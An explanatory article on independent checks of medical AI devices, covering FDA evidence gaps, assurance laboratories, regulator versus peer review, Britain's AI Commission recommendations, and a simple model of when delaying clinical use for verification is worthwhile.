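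Radiology accounts for most of the shortage. AuntMinnie reports that three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered prospective trial. That leaves 31 of the other 298 devices with one, or about 10%. What the products do may explain part of the difference. Software that sharpens a scan or measures a bone may not need a trial with deaths as an outcome, but software that sets the order in which a doctor reads scans can delay a diagnosis.

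The study shows that outsiders can rarely find a trial with a plan fixed in advance and a list of everyone who took part, the two things that helped investigators most when they rechecked drug trials. It doesn't show that the other 1,323 devices fail, and most of them presumably had some kind of test on old records, since the FDA expects evidence of performance. The true number of trials is probably higher than 34, because researchers can register a trial in another country or describe it without naming the product.

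According to The Medical Republic, Abulibdeh and colleagues write that other countries have traditionally treated FDA approval as a "de facto passport" for AI devices. An error missed in one confidential review can therefore reach patients in many countries.

The researchers propose that the FDA require evidence in stages, much as it does for drugs. A company would test the product on old records from a representative group of patients before clearance, study it in working hospitals around the time of clearance, and run trials of patient outcomes at several hospitals afterwards. epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that the researchers consider checks by hospitals more realistic for now. A hospital could keep a list of approved AI tools, as it does for drugs, and add a tool only after checking it against local standards. Large hospitals may manage this, but small ones are unlikely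 to have the staff.

### Assurance laboratories

One answer to the staff shortage is for a few specialist laboratories to test products for everyone. In a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers from American hospitals, universities and companies proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories. The laboratories would hold data from varied patient groups, test developers' models against common standards and report the results. Two federal officials, one from the FDA, co-wrote the proposal. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of hospitals and technology companies, set out to build the network.

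Republicans in Congress objected to the plan in 2024 because CHAI's members included some of the largest companies and hospitals in the field, which might end up judging smaller competitors. The Trump administration's health department publicly distanced itself from CHAI in 2025. CHAI can still offer voluntary tests, but no American law requires developers to take them.

The critics raised a fair concern about conflicts of interest, since several of the hospitals best equipped to run a laboratory also develop and license their own AI. That concern justifies choosing other laboratories or having a rival's product tested elsewhere, but not letting developers keep testing their own products unchecked. A fixed fee, paid to a central office that assigns the laboratory, would solve most of the problem.

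A national laboratory also can't predict how software will perform at every hospital. Results for Epic's second sepsis model, for example, varied between hospitals. Michael Pencina, who co-wrote the proposal, had also argued for testing at each hospital. The two approaches are compatible, because a laboratory can check once for everyone for data leakage and for subgroups in which the software performs poorly, and each hospital can then run a shorter test on its own patients.

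### Whether a confidential review counts as peer review

Official reviewers have legal powers that investigators lack, but they are much less free to tell anyone what they found.

| | Notified body under the AI Act | EU market authority under the AI Act | FDA reviewer, 510(k) | Independent investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Yes, where needed | Yes, where needed | Usually descriptions; may ask for more | If the holder agrees |
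| Trained model | Last resort | Can test the product | Seldom | If the developer agrees |
| Source code | No specific right | Last resort | Seldom | If the developer agrees |
| Hospital's own records | No specific right | No specific right | Rarely, by inspection | If the hospital agrees |
| May publish detailed findings | No | Within limits | Within limits | If the contract allows |

The strongest argument for counting a regulator's review as peer review is that the reviewers are qualified, don't work for the company and can insist on answers. Journal reviewers usually have only a few hours and don't see the data. Journal review is also mostly confidential, so readers seldom learn who the reviewers were or what they objected to.

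A regulator's review gives readers only a decision and perhaps a short summary, without the methods and results they could dispute in a journal article. If the regulator's reviewers accepted a weak argument, nobody outside can point it out.

An FDA reviewer can also decide whether a product is equivalent to an older one without deciding whether the company's journal article is right. If the reviewer finds a mistake in the article, the company can correct its application in private and leave the article unchanged. Something similar happened with Study 329. By Healy's account, GSK described the trial to the FDA as negative in 2002, but the journal article carried no warning until 2025.

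A confidential review can verify a study, sometimes strongly, but it can't replace peer review of a scientific claim. It could come much closer if regulators published their reasoning. The FDA already does this for new drugs, releasing its staff's medical and statistical reviews with trade secrets removed. For an AI device, it could publish which version it reviewed, how many patients the company excluded, whether anyone checked for overlap between training and test patients, and how the product performed in each group. None of this would identify a patient or let a competitor copy the model.

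How companies pay for reviews also matters. A company pays the FDA a fee fixed by law and can't choose the reviewer. Notified bodies must follow strict rules on independence, but a manufacturer can take its next product to a different one. If notified bodies published their reasoning, outsiders could at least see whether some were more lenient than others.

### Britain's 44 recommendations

The United Kingdom is rewriting its rules for medical AI and could build outside checks into them. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The two chairs write in the foreword that any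 technology "has to prove its worth".

#### Evidence and testing

Under the main proposal on evidence in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a new model would get a provisional authorisation, and a few health providers would use it under close supervision. If it performed well and safely, the MHRA would extend the authorisation. The document compares this approach to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Devices would also remain under continuous monitoring for as long as they were in use.

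Some products currently reach patients without any outside review. Many makers of AI software classify their own products as Class I, the lowest-risk category, and register them without further checks. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article on a health-technology news site, the Commission found that this limits understanding of the products' risks and benefits, and that some of them may need more oversight. It wants a new classification system, more regular performance reports, a way for manufacturers to report when a product gets worse, and fines for companies that break the law.

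Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, written before the final recommendations, called for national platforms to test algorithms independently on benchmark datasets. Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's longer account mentions such a platform, or a right for independent investigators to examine a developer's data. Both describe a system in which manufacturers, hospitals and the regulator produce the evidence and exchange it among themselves.

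HTN reports that 61% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence thought the current clinical evidence requirements were insufficient, and 73% disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so these figures don't show what the public or the profession as a whole thinks.

#### What the public would learn

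The Commission wants anyone to be able to search for safety information on a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, and wants patients to know when AI is used in their care. Searchable incident reports would be useful, but they depend on somebody noticing the software's mistakes. When a scan reader misses a cancer, nobody may find out for two years, and it may be hard to tell whether the software contributed. A product could have no reported incidents because its errors are hard to see. A doctor would learn much more from test results that include the number of patients and the performance in each group.

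#### What the government has promised

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Some of the promises are firmer than others. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps:

| Step | Timing |
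|---|---|
| Draft guidance on how manufacturers may change AI devices after approval | By December 2026 |
| Consultation on which AI products count as medical devices, and in which class | To begin in 2027 |
| Plan with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | The government will explore it |

The MHRA also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies test products and regulatory methods under supervision. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after they reach the market, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

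Some evidence supports this emphasis on monitoring. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled tests alone do not adequately reproduce how products perform in real use. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, MHRA chief executive Lawrence Tallon has said he wants a more proportionate barrier to entering the market, followed by much more sophisticated monitoring.

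If the requirements for clinical use are lowered before adequate monitoring is in place, the monitoring may remain inadequate. Monitoring can reveal some faults quickly, such as the excess recalls when Google's breast-screening software ran in London, but missed cancers take much longer to appear. Testing software on data from past patients whose outcomes are already known can reveal those misses years earlier than monitoring can.

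### What the Health Data Research Service could do

Britain is also building a national service that could supply those old records. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, announced the Health Data Research Service in April 2025, with up to £600 million in joint funding. Researchers currently apply to many separate bodies for NHS data. The service is meant to give them a single point of access to national datasets, which they will analyse in secure environments.

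The service could work for verifiers much as CASD does for French economists, approving each verifier once and then supplying records from many hospitals. It could also keep a frozen copy of the dataset behind each published AI study and record which patients the researchers left out.

Whether the service does any of this depends on decisions about its purpose. The announcement presented it mainly as a way to speed up new research and clinical trials. To support verification, it would also have to accept checking old results as a valid use of the data, charge little for it, and allow investigators to bring in trained models and publish freely. Adding these rules while the service is new would be much easier than changing hundreds of contracts later.

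The Health Data Research Service can't compel a company to hand over its model or the data the company holds. The MHRA could make both a condition of staged authorisation, and the service would then provide a place to test the model and patient data to test it on.

### Where a check could fit

Between a finished study and the first patient, there are several points at which somebody could require a check.

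| Point | Who could require it | Likely delay to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Journal | About a month if the data are ready; none if the company isn't waiting for the article |
| During regulatory review | FDA, MHRA or notified body | Little or none if both run at the same time |
| Before purchase | Hospital or national health service | Months for the first test; perhaps days for a repeat |
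| Silent running in the hospital | Hospital | Weeks or months |
| Supervised first use | MHRA, through staged authorisation | None, but patients bear the risk |

The first estimate is based on cascad's certificates in France, and the third on the London test of eye-screening software, where packaging the products took most of the time. Once the software is installed and working, testing a new version should take little time.

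Running the independent check during regulatory review is attractive because the product can't be sold yet. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company, and European certification often takes more than a year. A check that starts the day the company applies and finishes in two months would not delay either process. The company would have to freeze and package the version it wants to sell before applying, which it can do while writing the application.

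Buyers may be able to act sooner than regulators, because a health service can put a condition in a contract without a new law. If the NHS, which runs most British hospitals, made independent testing a condition, a company that refused to let anyone test its software could not sell to it. According to HTN, the Commission already wants contracts between manufacturers and health providers to state each side's commitments on risk. Those commitments could include an independent test.

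Companies' main objection is that they already go through too many checks. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, complains of duplicated assurance and procurement work across the NHS, and wants one assessment to give a product access everywhere. This request is reasonable and compatible with stricter testing. If one independent investigator thoroughly checked the data, code and model and published the results, hospitals would not each have to send the company a questionnaire. They would only need to run the software on their own patients for a while, without acting on its output, to see whether the thresholds suited them.

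A certificate should also name the exact version of the software. If the company changes the model, someone has to decide whether the old result still applies. The MHRA's guidance on changes could require the company to rerun the same hidden test after any change that might affect accuracy.

### When a delay is worth it

Delaying clinical use to check a study can also harm patients. If the software would have found cancers that doctors miss, some of those cancers will go undiscovered each month that patients wait for it. Whether the check is still worth the delay depends on how likely the study is to be seriously wrong, how often the check would catch the problem, and how long the flawed product would otherwise stay in use.

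Suppose a screening programme is about to adopt an AI system. If the system works, it will find five extra cancers a month. If it is flawed, it will cause doctors to miss five a month that they would have found without it. Let p be the chance that it is flawed, c the chance that a check would reveal this, d the delay in months and T the number of months before anyone would notice the flaw without a check. The check saves more cancers than it costs if

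p × c × 5 × T > (1 − p) × 5 × d

The fives cancel, so the check is worthwhile whenever p is greater than

d / (d + c × T)

If a check catches half of all serious flaws, the chance of a flaw has to be at least this high:

| Delay caused by the check | Flaw otherwise noticed after 6 months | Flaw otherwise noticed after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 month | 25% | 8% |
| 2 months | 40% | 14% |
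| 6 months | 67% | 33% |
| 12 months | 80% | 50% |

Nobody knows the chance of a serious flaw in a medical AI study, and it surely varies between products. Still, delaying clinical use by one or two months for checks could be justified for a product whose errors would stay hidden for years, while a year's delay would be hard to defend for almost any product. Good monitoring shortens the time before someone notices a flaw, which weakens the case for a long check beforehand. This supports the MHRA's approach for faults that show up quickly, such as too many false alarms, but much less for those that take longer to appear, such as missed cancers.

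The example overstates the benefit of the check in one respect, because an error in a study doesn't always make the product harmful. A model whose true sensitivity is 81% instead of the published 85% may still help patients, and holding it back would then lead to avoidable deaths. The example also leaves out false alarms by the investigator, which would delay a good product. But it understates the benefit by considering only one screening programme. If other programmes or countries would adopt the product based on the same review, a single check could prevent the same harm in all of them, while only the first programme would have to wait.

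Health authorities could therefore set the length of the check by risk. A quick look at the published evidence might be enough for software that drafts a letter for a doctor to read. Software that clears patients without a human seeing their scans should have its data and labels fully checked before it is used, since no doctor would be there to catch its mistakes. If the investigator misses her deadline but the company supplied everything on time, the regulator could let a few hospitals use the product under supervision while she finishes. A company that caused the delay by withholding data would have to wait until the check is complete.
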